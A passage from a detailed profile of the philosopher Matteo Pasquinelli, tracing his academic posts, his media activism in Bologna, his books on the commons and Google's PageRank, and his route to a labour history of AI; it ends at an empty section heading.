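# Matteo Pasquinelli: career, writings and path to the study of AI

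## Degrees, university posts and research grants

Matteo Pasquinelli is an Italian philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence, labour and capitalism. He is associate professor of philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where he runs AIMODELS, a five-year research project on the history of AI models. Before his first recorded university post, he worked in Italian media activism, around the mailing list Rekombinant and the anthology *Media Activism* (2002). His best-known book, *The Eye of the Master* (2023), won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an annual award for Marxist scholarship. In it he argues that engineers build AI by imitating how employers have already divided work among people, and that the usual account, in which engineers copy the brain, is historically wrong. He is read mainly for this argument, which treats AI as part of the history of work, a subject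 to which labour historians can contribute more than they can to debates about whether machines can think.

### Terms

Operaismo, or "workerism", is a current of Italian Marxism that began in the early 1960s. Its writers argued that workers' struggles drive capitalist development, because employers redesign machines and reorganise production in response to workers' resistance to the existing arrangement. On this view, a new machine is partly a response to conflict, and one can study it as such.

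Antonio Negri, Paolo Virno and others later extended this analysis from the factory to knowledge, language and communication, which they regard as forms of labour. Adherents of this later current, called post-operaismo, developed the thesis of cognitive capitalism, which holds that profit now comes largely from capturing what people know and how they cooperate. Karakilic (2016), in *The Limits of Cognitive Capitalism*, presents cognitive capitalism as a "third capitalism", after the mercantile and industrial ones. *Pedagogies of cognitive capitalism* (2011) also traces the lineage to the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Michel Foucault.

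In his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx used the English phrase "general intellect" for the social knowledge that production draws on. He mainly meant knowledge built into machinery. Post-operaists also locate it in living workers' capacity to speak, learn and work together.

Pasquinelli taught media philosophy at the University of Arts and Design (HfG) in Karlsruhe, where the field shares a department with art research. Media philosophy is the study of how writing, images, film and computers shape what people can perceive and think. It is a university field mainly in German-speaking countries.

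Historical epistemologists study how scientific concepts and instruments arise from historical practices, including work. As an example, the AIMODELS team cites the economist Henryk Grossmann in Ca' Foscari University's *AI MODELS*. Grossmann argued in 1946 that Descartes' philosophy had its roots in machine building, so his method was mechanical before it was mathematical. The team also draws on the historian of science Peter Damerow, who described a cycle in which people use a tool until they form a mental model of it, then build that model into new tools, which change how the next generation thinks.

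### From Bologna to Venice

| Period | Degree or post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | MA | Bologna |
| By July 2015 | PhD | London |
| By July 2015 | Visiting assistant professor, humanities and media studies | Pratt Institute, New York |
| Undated, probably 2016 or 2017 | Visiting professor of media theory | HfG Karlsruhe |
| 2017 to October 2023 | Professor of media theory, later of media philosophy | HfG Karlsruhe |
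| Since 1 November 2023 | Associate professor, logic and philosophy of science | Ca' Foscari, Venice |

Pasquinelli's degrees are the least documented part of the record. The fullest entry is one line in *Matteo Pasquinelli* (2016), a note from the Berlin arts organisation Berliner Festspiele: "MA, Bologna; PhD, London". The author page from his publisher, meson press, also titled *Matteo Pasquinelli*, lists only the London PhD. His published biographies give the city of the doctorate but not the university, year or thesis title.

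A student project listed for 2011 at Queen Mary, a college of the University of London, may be Pasquinelli's thesis. *The Asymmetrical Condition*, on new forms of conflict in the knowledge economy and in new media, appears in a lecturer's list of projects he or she supervised. The subject would suit Pasquinelli, and the lecturer took part in a circle with interests very close to his. The circle organised seminars on rent and cognitive capitalism in 2008, and a book launch in 2009 with Franco Berardi, a co-founder of Rekombinant. But the list gives neither the students' names nor the degrees they were working towards, so attributing the project to Pasquinelli would be a guess.

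Pasquinelli won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, in the 2022 competition. The ERC reserves these grants for people who took their doctorate roughly seven to twelve years earlier, with extensions for parental leave and similar interruptions. This suggests he took his doctorate in the first half of the 2010s, or somewhat earlier if he had an extension.

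Pasquinelli was lecturing at universities well before he had a documented post at one. His own list of talks includes a seminar at the California Institute of the Arts and a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, both in November 2010, and a seminar at Humboldt University in Berlin in April 2011. The organisers of Incredible Machines, a conference where he spoke while preparing an exhibition that opened in Berlin in 2014, introduced him as a "writer, curator and academic researcher" and gave no affiliation. He may have lived on fees, commissions and perhaps a doctoral stipend, but no document establishes how he earned his living.

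The first post with a date is at Pratt, a private art and design school in New York. The publisher's record for *Introduction* (Pasquinelli, 2015), the opening chapter of an anthology he edited on machine intelligence, lists him as a visiting assistant professor there on 14 July 2015. *Matteo Pasquinelli*, a speaker's note from the Berlin cultural centre HKW, gives the same job title that October. By February 2016, Berliner Festspiele had dropped the word "visiting". In the American system, a visiting assistant professor usually has a short contract, while an assistant professor is often on the way to a permanent job. Someone probably shortened the title. A promotion between October and February, followed by a departure for Germany within about a year, is less likely.

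Pasquinelli's title at Karlsruhe changed at least twice. *Matteo Pasquinelli*, an undated note by transmediale, a Berlin festival of digital art, lists him as visiting professor in media theory. Former West's *Matteo Pasquinelli* (2017), from an art research project, lists him as professor in media theory and says he divides his time between Berlin and Karlsruhe. The journal Glass Bead, which held a launch event in Karlsruhe in November 2017, gave him the same title. A later transmediale note, for the 2020 festival, calls him professor in media philosophy and adds that he was coordinating KIM, the research group on AI that he had founded. HfG Karlsruhe's later author page, *Matteo Pasquinelli*, lists him as professor of media philosophy for the whole period from 2017 to 2023. Counts of his time there can differ because the period spans seven calendar years but is shorter than seven full years.

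HfG Karlsruhe told prospective doctoral students in its *PhD application guidelines* that Pasquinelli would leave for Ca' Foscari in Venice "as of November 1, 2023" and would supervise no new projects in Karlsruhe.

Most of the other notes go back to Pasquinelli himself, as their shared errors show. In an earlier version of his *Biography*, Pasquinelli wrote that he "as been teaching" at Pratt and Karlsruhe, and the same error appears in *Matteo Pasquinelli*, an entry on Monoskop, a wiki on art and media. The phrase "research focuses the intersection", which is missing "on", appears in that biography, both transmediale notes and HfG Karlsruhe's author page. When these notes agree on a title or a year, they therefore count as one source.

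Pasquinelli's own accounts of his career also contain mistakes. The current version of his *Biography* dates "The Nooscope Manifested", his essay with the artist Vladan Joler, to 2022, but his own bibliography and the publication list in Ca' Foscari University's *Matteo Pasquinelli* both give 2021. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason to prefer staff records, admissions notices and grant records wherever they exist. Such records cover the sequence of posts he has held since 2017, while nearly everything about the years before 2015 rests on his own account.

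### The grant and AIMODELS

Pasquinelli was still in Germany when the ERC grant was announced. HfG Karlsruhe put the budget at about 2 million euros over five years in *ERC Consolidator Grant 2022 for Prof. Matteo Pasquinelli*. This was an ordinary size for the scheme, since the ERC gave 657 million euros to 321 researchers from 37 countries in that round, an average of just over 2 million each. It is still a lot of money for a philosopher, whose main costs are salaries and travel, and is enough to employ a small team.

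When HfG Karlsruhe announced Pasquinelli's ERC project, AIMODELS, it did not mention where the project would run. CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists a host institution in Venice, and the work began there in 2024, a few months after he arrived as a professor. The ERC allows winners to move a grant from one university to another, so he may have applied through Karlsruhe and then transferred the grant, or applied with Venice as host from the start, and the public record fits both. AIMODELS has been the centre of his work in Venice since then and runs until 2028.

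The full title is "The Culture of Algorithmic Models: Advancing the Historical Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence". An algorithmic model here is what a machine-learning program produces when it adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. The engineer chooses a general architecture and a training procedure, whereas a scientist who writes an equation for a planet's orbit decides what form the equation takes. In the CORDIS entry, Pasquinelli dates the invention of such models to research on artificial neural networks in the mid-1950s and contends that nobody has yet written a coherent history of it. He asks what logical and technical form machine learning has and where that form came from, and sets aside the question of whether machines can think.

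He promised three things in the CORDIS entry, and the team has since reworded all of them on its own site.

The first objective is a new history of AI. The team originally described this as a history of algorithmic models and their part in the growth of statistics, computer science and neural networks. It now describes it as a history of "the definitions and metrics of intelligence", which gives translation practices as much attention as technical models. The team still aims to fill gaps in the history of connectionism, the approach to AI that uses networks of simple, neuron-like units. It starts there with the Perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built and which the team counts as the first working neural network. But the history now also covers work from well before the 1950s, including Charles Babbage's calculating engines, nineteenth-century experiments that timed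 mental processes, and the IQ test. The team includes these because it reasons that people had to measure mental work before they could automate it.

The second is a new epistemology of AI, an account of what kind of knowledge these models contain and how they acquire it. It has changed the least. The team compares machine learning with human learning, using the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's work on how children develop concepts and Damerow's cycle of tools and mental models.

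The third concerns present-day effects. Pasquinelli first proposed to study what large general-purpose models such as BERT, GPT-3 and Codex do to "work automation, data governance, and digital culture". The team now uses DALL-E and ChatGPT as its examples and lists effects on knowledge production, creativity, education, translation and cultural heritage. The change of examples is unsurprising, because the models in the 2022 application were out of date before the project started. The removal of work automation from the list is more striking, since Pasquinelli's reputation rests on a labour theory of AI. Labour now appears in the part of the project about origins, where the team puts the measurement of labour at the root of AI's whole history.

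On the project site, the team argues that AI imitates collective intelligence more than individual intelligence, because the models depend on vast stores of cultural heritage and everyday communication. This is close to what post-operaists meant by the older Marxist term "general intellect", although the team does not use the term there.

### From media theory to philosophy of science

Italian universities assign each member of their academic staff to an official discipline, which matters for hiring and promotion. Ca' Foscari University lists Pasquinelli under Logic and Philosophy of Science, code PHIL-02/A. The discipline is not limited to formal logic. The university's staff page for Matteo Vagelli, a researcher in the same department and under the same code, lists historical epistemology and the thought of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Ian Hacking among his main fields. The history of scientific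 concepts therefore counts as philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari, and Pasquinelli's work fits the category.

He has also changed how he describes his work. In 2015 he placed his lectures between "political philosophy, media theory and cognitive sciences". In his current biography he omits media theory and places his research between philosophy of mind and language, political economy, and techniques of automation such as AI.

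The new official label described work he had already been doing for most of a decade. He won the ERC grant while he was a professor of media philosophy, and the grant's title already included "historical epistemology". The doctoral fields he covered in Karlsruhe included the history of science and technology and the philosophy of mind. In 2015 he published an article on Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher of medicine who did much to establish historical epistemology in France.

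He kept writing for his earlier readership after he changed discipline. Ca' Foscari's list for 2026 includes an article on the comparative epistemology of AI models in the academic journal *AI & Society*. It also includes two items in *e-flux journal*, an art magazine he has written for since at least 2015. One is a co-written essay on political theology in Silicon Valley, and the other is an issue on labour and automation that he edited with Elena Vogman. The university's list for 2024 puts "Optimal Brain Damage", which he made with Bruce Andrews, under art projects.

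## Media activism and early political writing, 2000 to 2010

Pasquinelli began writing about machines and labour in Bologna's activist scene, where people often worked collectively and under shared names. His signed texts, from 2002 onwards, show what he thought and when. Accounts of the projects he belonged to are weaker evidence, because he or his colleagues probably wrote many of them.

### The Bologna projects

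Pasquinelli's biography for a 2005 conference mentions Luther Blissett among the activist projects he had dealt with, but gives no role or date. Luther Blissett was a name that anyone could use, taken from an English footballer who had once played for AC Milan. Between 1994 and 1999, hundreds of artists and activists, many of them in Bologna, signed it to hoaxes, pamphlets and a bestselling historical novel. Better evidence of any part Pasquinelli played may never turn up, because the people who used the name meant to hide who had done what.

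Telestreet was a network of neighbourhood television stations that activists set up while Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister of Italy. Berlusconi owned the country's main private television group, and his office also gave him power over the public broadcaster. The Austrian art magazine springerin (2003) put the two broadcasters' combined share of television advertising at 97 per cent.

The first station, Orfeo TV, went on air in Bologna on 21 June 2002, using a weak transmitter and a modified aerial. Hackcurio's *Telestreet Pirates of the Airwaves* describes how its members looked for "shadow cones", places where a hill or a building blocked a commercial channel, so that a small station could use the frequency without being drowned out. In Bologna the blocked channel was MTV. Pasquinelli's *FWD* (2003), a report he sent to the international mailing list Nettime, puts the cost of the equipment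 at 1,000 euros and its range at 400 metres. It adds that the stations broadcast for only a few hours a week and were pirates under Italian law.

In February 2003, 25 stations around the country played the same video cassette as their first joint broadcast. Kunstinstituut Melly's *Orfeo TV Telestreet*, a note from a Rotterdam art centre, gives a later figure, probably from the activists, of about 250 stations with 10 to 15 people each. Berardi told the German weekly Jungle World that television could never be "good", and that the network wanted to break with a model in which a few people transmit and everyone else watches.

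According to springerin, Pasquinelli and Berardi were among the core members of Orfeo TV. This is good evidence because it came from outside the group while the station was running. But Jungle World credited Berardi alone as the initiator. The index of *Hacked Transmissions*, Alessandra Renzi's scholarly book on Telestreet, has entries for Berardi and Orfeo TV but none for Pasquinelli, although it includes many theorists whom Renzi merely cites. The omission suggests that he was much less visible than Berardi, though not that he did little, since Renzi concentrates on Naples.

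By April 2003 Pasquinelli was working on Urban TV, a project he had joined "after Telestreet". It was meant to be an open-access channel, larger than a street station and smaller than a satellite channel, first in Bologna and then in other cities. In the Nettime report he named problems he thought other projects had left unsolved, including continuous programming, transparent funding and economic independence.

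Pasquinelli's role is clearest in Rekombinant, the mailing list he and Berardi launched on 22 July 2000, according to Monoskop's *Rekombinant*. Berardi, known as Bifo, had belonged to the workerist group Potere operaio and helped found Radio Alice, a Bologna pirate station that the authorities shut down after it chronicled the unrest of 1977. He then fled to Paris and worked with Guattari.

Rekombinant was a "listblog", a moderated mailing list whose messages also appeared as a weblog on a website, where non-subscribers could read them. Messages had to have a clear subject line and be in plain text, without attachments. Most debates took place in Italian or English, but the editors encouraged messages in the other main European languages because they were wary of the dominance of English.

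The list covered radical philosophy, social conflicts, media activism, autonomous universities and "libidinal economy", the study of desire as an economic force. Monoskop reports around 1,700 subscribers, most of them in Italy, and names Pasquinelli as list editor in 2009. The text reads like the list's own description, and nobody outside the list seems to have counted the subscribers. Its wording implies that all 1,700 posted every day, which can't be literally true, and most of them presumably only read the posts.

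*Franco ”Bifo” Berardi*, a speaker's biography from the arts organisation Pixelache Helsinki, dates the launch of the Rekombinant website to 2002. Both dates may be right if the list began in 2000 and the website in its later form followed in 2002. If only one is right, the 2000 date is more likely, because it is exact to the day and comes from a text about the list itself.

### A manual for independent media

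*Media Activism* grew out of the same circle. The Roman publisher DeriveApprodi published it in September 2002, and Pasquinelli signed the introduction in Bologna that summer. The subtitle describes the book, fairly accurately, as an international map and a user's manual. A "toolbox" of concepts precedes chapters on Indymedia (the network of activist news sites that started at the Seattle protests of 1999), video, radio and television, a public domain for the media, plans for a world media forum, and groups that monitor the press. Pasquinelli wrote five of the pieces, three of them on video and television. Berardi contributed one on the conflict between the internet and "videocracy".

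Pasquinelli (2002) begins his introduction to *Media Activism* with a failure on his own side. The protests at the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001 were the most filmed event in the movement's history, yet the organisers had left the media off their agenda entirely. He blames this on an Italian left that thought of labour as manual work and looked down on machines. English-speaking activists had paid more attention to the media, but in his view they had mostly asked for truthful and independent information, which he considered too modest a demand.

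He wanted activists to treat the media as means of production and to take them over. He argued that television and the internet produce economic value, needs and desires as well as pictures of the world, so the people who communicate through them are working. He therefore rewrote the hacker slogan "information wants to be free" as "Information wants to be General Intellect", and called for a post-operaist debate on the labour of communication. In the same passage he cites Marx's "Fragment on Machines", the part of the notebooks where the term "general intellect" occurs, so he was reading Marx on machinery at least two decades before *The Eye of the Master*.

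He also criticised fellow media activists who trusted technology to bring freedom automatically and forgot the many people without internet access, an attitude he called "technonarcissism". He wrote that technology produces ideology, as institutions and architecture do. Yet he admitted that cheap cameras and the internet had done more for independent media than any new political idea.

The book's terms of use let readers copy, pirate and modify it, but not for commercial or institutional ends. Pasquinelli described this as copyright "upwards" and copyleft (using copyright law to keep a work free to share) "downwards". He rejected the GNU Free Documentation License, the standard free licence for texts, because he thought it gave no protection against large publishing houses.

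A Spanish version of the manual, *Mediactivismo*, followed in 2003. Monoskop credits the translation to the Asamblea Florida Este, probably one of the neighbourhood assemblies that Argentinians formed after the economic collapse of 2001.

### London and Amsterdam

By the time of the conference The Art and Politics of Netporn, held in Amsterdam on 30 September and 1 October 2005, Pasquinelli had left Bologna and was working in London as a freelance curator and critic. The Institute of Network Cultures, a research centre run by the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink, hosted the conference. Lovink had co-written the opening piece of *Media Activism*.

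Pasquinelli's biography there calls him the conference's "stimulator" and co-curator. The Institute of Network Cultures credits the concept to the media scholar Katrien Jacobs alone, but its later call for articles, *Reminder*, lists Jacobs, Pasquinelli and Lovink as organisers. He evidently helped to run an event that was mainly Jacobs's idea. He shared credit with Jacobs and Marije Janssen for the concept of the follow-up festival, C'Lick Me, held at the Paradiso in Amsterdam on 2 June 2007.

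The three also edited *C'Lick Me*, the reader launched that day (Jacobs, Janssen and Pasquinelli, 2007). It collects two years of debate among academics, artists and activists, including Berardi. The editors wanted to study internet pornography without either the early excitement about it or the wish to censor it, and complained that dubious businesses and filtering software had dominated the field. The contents range from the underground of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, to economic data and "war pornography". Ca' Foscari's publication record names only Pasquinelli and Jacobs as editors.

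A year later, the publisher nai010 described him as an Amsterdam-based writer and a researcher at Queen Mary in London. This makes it more likely that the student project listed there for 2011 was his thesis.

### The argument of *Animal Spirits*

*Animal Spirits: A Bestiary of the Commons* (2008) was his first book as sole author. A commons is a resource that people share and look after together. In the 2000s many writers saw free software, Wikipedia and Creative Commons, a set of licences that let authors permit some copying in advance, as a new commons. Pasquinelli wanted a commons too, but he complained that supporters of "free culture" had overlooked both the conflicts among the people who share and the companies that make money from them.

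The title comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used "animal spirits" for the irrational impulses behind investment and economic cycles. Pasquinelli begins with human nature, taking from Virno the view that people are naturally aggressive and compete through language as much as they cooperate through it. He concludes that a politics that relies on people being naturally generous online will fail.

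Pasquinelli then argues that every system, biological or technical, depends on energy from outside, so the digital world cannot be a separate realm. "There is no Second Life, no autonomous cyberspace", he writes, in a passage that the media theorist McKenzie Wark quotes in Public Seminar's *Animal Spirits* (2015). (Second Life was an online virtual world, fashionable at the time.) He uses "digitalism" for the belief that people can exchange information as gifts without regard to the labour, matter and energy involved. His main examples are the American legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Yochai Benkler, who stress that a file, unlike a loaf of bread, is still there for others after someone has used it. Pasquinelli replies that this is not true of the computers, cables and labour that file sharing requires.

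Pasquinelli borrows the idea of the parasite from the French philosopher Michel Serres, for whom a parasite takes energy and gives back only information. Marxists had often compared capital to a vampire, but a parasite needs its host alive, and the companies that live off free culture likewise want sharing to continue. In his review of *Animal Spirits*, Jason Read (2009) interprets the book as an attack on the cult of the immaterial and the creative. He gives the example of two people sharing a file while a third party, who owns the network or the hardware, profits.

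Pasquinelli calls this income rent, because the owner earns it by controlling access, without having to organise the work. He follows the economist Carlo Vercellone in declaring that "rent is the new profit". On this view, abolishing copyright would not free anyone from exploitation. In a Madrid lecture, *Common, Rent, Sabotage* (Pasquinelli, 2009), he cited Google and Facebook as examples of a "capitalism without intellectual property" that supports free culture and profits from it. He also observed that ordinary courts enforce Creative Commons licences, so this commons depends on the state.

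His second beast, the hydra, stands for gentrification. Artists and students make a district attractive, landlords raise the rents, and the people who made the district's reputation have to leave. He uses Berlin, Amsterdam and Barcelona as examples and criticizes the American urbanist Richard Florida, who had advised cities to attract a "creative class". This is the most concrete part of the argument, because rent has its everyday meaning here and it is easy to see who loses. The last beast, a two-headed eagle, stands for power and desire in images of war and pornography, a subject he continues from the netporn conference.

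He proposed both a legal and a political alternative. The legal one was "copyfarleft", software developer Dmytri Kleiner's idea for a licence that lets workers' cooperatives use a work commercially but bars ordinary companies from doing so. Pasquinelli had chosen similar terms for *Media Activism* six years earlier, but they distinguished between commercial and non-commercial use rather than between kinds of owner. The political alternative was sabotage of rent. Squatters were fighting property owners in the city while internet activists fought copyright, and he thought the financial crisis gave them a chance to join forces against speculation in both areas.

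### Objections and second thoughts

In a review with the same title as the book, the Dutch new media writer Willem van Weelden (2009) liked the book's energy but objected that Pasquinelli tried to do too much in too little space and did not connect the theory well enough to the material analysis. The book's proposals support his criticism. Copyfarleft is at least a definite rule, but a call for sabotage needs to be specific about who would do what to which owner.

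A shorter review appeared on Masters of Media, a blog by students at the University of Amsterdam. Tuinema (2009) found the meaning of the metaphors not always obvious, and his own review is inconsistent about them, assigning the creative city to the hydra in one paragraph and to the eagle in another. He also found the chapter on pornography thin because it relied so heavily on the novelist J. G. Ballard.

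Wark had a personal stake because Pasquinelli had accused Wark's earlier work of digitalism. Wark partly accepted the charge and praised Pasquinelli's use of Serres, but raised two difficulties. The first was that Pasquinelli was writing with hindsight, whereas until the early 2000s it was reasonable to think that free culture might win. Free software had been organised since 1985, but Google went public and Facebook was founded only in 2004.

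The other concerns rent. The economist David Ricardo argued that land earns rent because nobody can make more good land, however high the price. But companies can make more routers. Wark concedes that a monopolist can also hold back supply, but suspects that "rent" has become an analogy. This seems right for hardware, where manufacturers compete, but less convincing for a social network that people cannot easily leave because everyone they know is on it.

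Pasquinelli's own page for the book lists nine reviews, including van Weelden's and Wark's, but no replies to them. His 2009 essay on Google's PageRank, which covers only that algorithm, is the closest thing to a reply on the question of scope.

Pasquinelli apparently changed his mind about part of the argument. He had presented a paper on "the ideology of free culture" at a seminar series in 2008 and published an article under nearly the same title in *Policy Futures in Education* in 2010. About seven years after the seminar, the website that hosted the paper replaced it with a notice. In that notice, *The Ideology of Free Culture*, Empson wrote on behalf of the site's editors that Pasquinelli no longer agreed with the text and wanted it removed, or at least kept out of searches for his name. This is one side of a quarrel, and Empson does not specify which claims Pasquinelli had given up.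 He probably changed his mind late, since a French article of his on digitalism came out in 2013. Ca' Foscari still lists the 2010 article among his publications.

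## How his essays moved from search engines and factories to AI

Pasquinelli came to AI through his work on Google. In 2009, the year after *Animal Spirits*, he published an essay on PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early success as a search engine. He then drew on a 1960s study of factory work for a theory of what web users contribute to such a machine, and by 2016 he was writing about machine learning. He often circulated texts years before journals printed them, so publication dates can be misleading.

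### Google as a rentier

PageRank treats a link as a recommendation and gives it more weight if it comes from a highly ranked page. Suppose the web has three pages, where A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Each page starts with a third of the total rank and in each round divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. After one round, A has a third (all of C's rank), B has a sixth (half of A's) and C has a half (the other half of A's plus all of B's). After many rounds, the shares settle at 40 per cent for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A ends up with twice the rank because its link comes from a highly ranked page that links to nothing else. Google's version also assumes that readers sometimes jump to a random page, which with the usual settings changes these figures by less than two percentage points.

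In *Google's PageRank Algorithm*, Pasquinelli (2009) traces the company's power and monopoly to the algorithm. He thought critics of Google, most of whom were then worried about surveillance, privacy and censorship, should ask how it makes money. Anyone who links to a page makes a small judgement about what is worth reading. Google collects these judgements for free, turns them into a ranking and uses the ranking to sell advertising. He extended the idea of rent from *Animal Spirits* to call the company a "rentier of the common intellect", and adapted a term of Guattari's to call its gain "network surplus value".

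He presented the essay in November 2009 at Society of the Query, a conference on search engines. The Institute of Network Cultures reported two objections. The first was that "common intellect" claims too much, because only people who publish on the web make links, and they are a fairly small group. The second was that Google didn't rank pages by PageRank alone but also used human evaluators. The second objection is more serious, because he had tied Google's monopoly to that one algorithm.

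Another weakness of the comparison with a landlord is that links are public, so a rival search engine can count them too. The comparison better fits the data that people give Google every time they search, which he also mentioned in the talk, because rivals can't see that data. As remedies he suggested an index made by hand, an open ranking algorithm or a "trust rank", but he didn't choose between them.

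### Alquati at Olivetti

If Google profits from links, making a link must count as work in some sense. Pasquinelli found an argument for this in the early operaismo writings of the sociologist Romano Alquati. Viewpoint Magazine's *Coresearch and Counter Research* (2013) describes how Alquati worked with Raniero Panzieri on the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in Turin and, after a split there, founded *Classe Operaia* with Mario Tronti and Negri in 1963.

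Olivetti made typewriters and calculators, and in 1959 it launched the Elea 9003, an early transistor computer. Alquati studied the company's factory in Ivrea through "conricerca", or co-research, in which workers take an active part and the researcher relies heavily on individual and group interviews. He wrote the study in five parts, according to Viewpoint Magazine's English translation, *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti (1961)* (2013). *Quaderni Rossi* printed the first two parts, awkwardly divided between two issues. After the split at the journal, it never printed the other three, which covered the workers' struggle, outlook and organisations.

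In *The Labour of Information*, an extract from his 2023 book, Pasquinelli explains the distinction he took from Alquati between control information and valorising information. Management gathers control information to watch the assembly line. Alquati thought the cybernetic equipment at Olivetti began as an extension of the company's bureaucracy, which could now follow workers' movements closely. Valorising information ("valorising" is the Marxist term for adding value) comes from the workers, who measure, judge and correct all day. These "micro-decisions", such as easing the pressure on a drill that starts to slip, shape the product and keep the machinery running properly. The machinery absorbs them, and their value ends up in the goods. Pasquinelli thinks Alquati was probably the first to bring numerical information into the definition of labour.

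He built his own theory on this in "Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine". *Theory, Culture & Society* published the essay online on 2 February 2014 and in an issue in May 2015, the date libraries use. In October 2011, he had sent the Nettime list the abstract of an earlier essay that already linked Alquati to the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer (Pasquinelli, 2011, *on 'machinic capitalism' and network surplus value*).

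In *Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine*, Pasquinelli (2014) starts from an observation by Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. A craftsman with a hammer supplies both the force and the guidance. In a factory, steam or another natural source supplies the force, and the worker supplies only the guidance, which is information. Pasquinelli concludes that industrial workers were "already information workers", long before anyone talked about a knowledge economy. Digital machines then make a second separation, between information and metadata, the data about who linked to what or called whom.

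Pasquinelli argues that companies and governments use metadata to put a value on social relations, improve their machines and predict what crowds will do. He uses PageRank as an example of the first two. It measures value by counting links, and it has improved by following its users' traffic, much as Olivetti's machinery absorbed its workers' decisions.

The comparison explains well how practical knowledge can enter a machine without any engineer having thought of it, but it is less convincing as an account of exploitation. Olivetti's workers needed the wage and had to obey a foreman, whereas most people who put a link on a web page do neither. Pasquinelli has to use "labour" very broadly to cover both cases, and he still does so when he writes about AI.

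### Two anthologies

In 2014 he edited *Gli algoritmi del capitale* ("The Algorithms of Capital") for the Verona publisher Ombre Corte. The book was about accelerationism, which on the left means the view that people should develop the technology capitalism has created further and use it for their own ends, rather than resist it as an older left would have. The subtitle also refers to "knowledge machines" and "the autonomy of the common". Pasquinelli thus linked accelerationism to the post-operaist hope that people who produce knowledge together could one day govern its machinery themselves. He was also writing theses on Marxism and accelerationism, with six in the 2013 German version and seven in the 2014 French version.

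Accelerationists often quote a line in Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* about the need "to accelerate the process". In his short talk *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, Pasquinelli complained that they quote only this line and skip the economics in the rest of the chapter. He was more interested in the chapter's notion of a "surplus value of code", which he took as the start of a political economy of computing. In a text from autumn 2014, Pasquinelli (2014) described cognitive capitalism as turning collective knowledge into "the machinic intelligence of new apparatuses". He mentioned Alquati's valorising information in the same sentence, so by then he had connected factory work with intelligent machines, though not yet with any particular kind of AI.

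*Alleys of Your Mind: Augmented Intelligence and Its Traumas* followed in 2015 from meson press. "Augmented intelligence" is the older idea that computers should extend human thinking rather than replace it. The "traumas" are errors, shocks and injuries, which the anthology treats as part of how minds and thinking machines develop. One contributor, Ana Teixeira Pinto, wrote about control in behaviourism and cybernetics. Pasquinelli's interest in trauma came through the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated soldiers with brain injuries and studied how they adapted. Pasquinelli wrote about Goldstein, Foucault and Canguilhem in a 2015 essay, and focused on Goldstein in another in 2016.

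Labour is much less prominent in this work than in the Alquati essay. It returns in "Capital Thinks Too", from December 2015, where Pasquinelli (2015) proposes to analyse money as a machine, by its inputs and outputs and the division of labour it brings about. The first title to mention machine learning in Ca' Foscari University's publication list is "Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning", from 2016.

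### KIM and AI Forensics

In Karlsruhe he began to teach AI. HfG Karlsruhe's *Artificial Intelligence and Media Philosophy, KIM* describes a programme that brought together students of art, philosophy and computer science for practical and theoretical courses in English, starting on 24 April 2018. The announcement said that "a critique and ethics of AI is still missing". This was an exaggeration even then, because critical books about algorithms had appeared in 2016 and early 2018, and Pasquinelli later drew on them.

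KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *Introduction to AI and neural networks* was open to first-year students. An early course was about what rights the "abnormal mind" has in an age obsessed with automating intelligence. Later courses listed by KIM include "War in the Age of Intelligent Machines" (summer 2022), "What is abstract labour?" (winter 2022–23) and a course on translation after ChatGPT (summer 2023). The last came months after ChatGPT's release, and Pasquinelli continued with the subject after moving to Venice.

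KIM's largest research project was AI Forensics. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, approved it in December 2021. Pasquinelli was to coordinate partners at Kassel, Durham, Cambridge and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They planned software that would let humanities researchers and civic organisations examine datasets too large to read by hand and analyse opaque models. KIM HfG Karlsruhe (2021) also announced four case studies on how companies produce face recognition, AI in humanitarian work, design methods that take account of bias, and image models in science.

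KIM gave the budget of *AI Forensics* as 1.4 million euros over three years. The Volkswagen Foundation, which funded the project, lists 1,283,800 euros and a period from July 2022 to December 2025 in its database, and its figures are safer to rely on. Pasquinelli left for Venice sixteen months after the project began. The project has since dropped "visual" from the title on its website, and its listed publications include a method for interpreting large language models, which process text, so the work had evidently widened beyond the planned focus on images. On his research page, Pasquinelli lists the final publication as forthcoming.

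### Neural networks, Marx and Hayek

His essays from these years give the historical background to his teaching. "Machines that Morph Logic", which Glass Bead published in 2017, starts with the logic gate, a component that always gives the same output for the same inputs. In a neural network, a feedback loop adjusts how each unit responds until the network recognises a pattern, so training changes the logic. He considered the result a distorted automation of intelligence, because the network arrives at a statistical guess. His author's note in the same journal mentions a book in preparation for Verso, provisionally titled *The Eye of the Master: Capital as Computation Cognition*. The subtitle later became *A Social History of Artificial Intelligence*, without the word "capital".

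"On the Origins of Marx's General Intellect" is about the phrase he had turned into a slogan in 2002. Pasquinelli (2019) places it in the context of industrial England, where people could appeal to the "general intellect of the country" in causes that were supposed to benefit everyone, so it was poorly suited to setting one class against another. Marx had earlier written that life determines consciousness, not the other way round. On Pasquinelli's reading, Marx applied the same reversal to industry and held that labour determines knowledge. This matters for AI because, if it is right, the knowledge in a machine comes from the way people worked before the machine existed. The reading also sets him somewhat apart from those post-operaists who treat knowledge as a productive force in its own right.

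"How to Make a Class", published in *Qui Parle* in June 2021, adds the economist Friedrich Hayek, best known for his defence of free markets, to the intellectual ancestors of neural networks. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), his theory of the mind, Hayek described perception as classification by a network of nerve connections. Rosenblatt cited the book when he presented the Perceptron. Pasquinelli uses this link to connect the history of neural networks with neoliberalism, and the "class" in his title can mean a category or a social class. In Hayek's work, markets and minds both produce order without a central planner. But the citation proves only that Rosenblatt knew the book, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already published a mathematical model of neural networks in 1943.

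### The Nooscope

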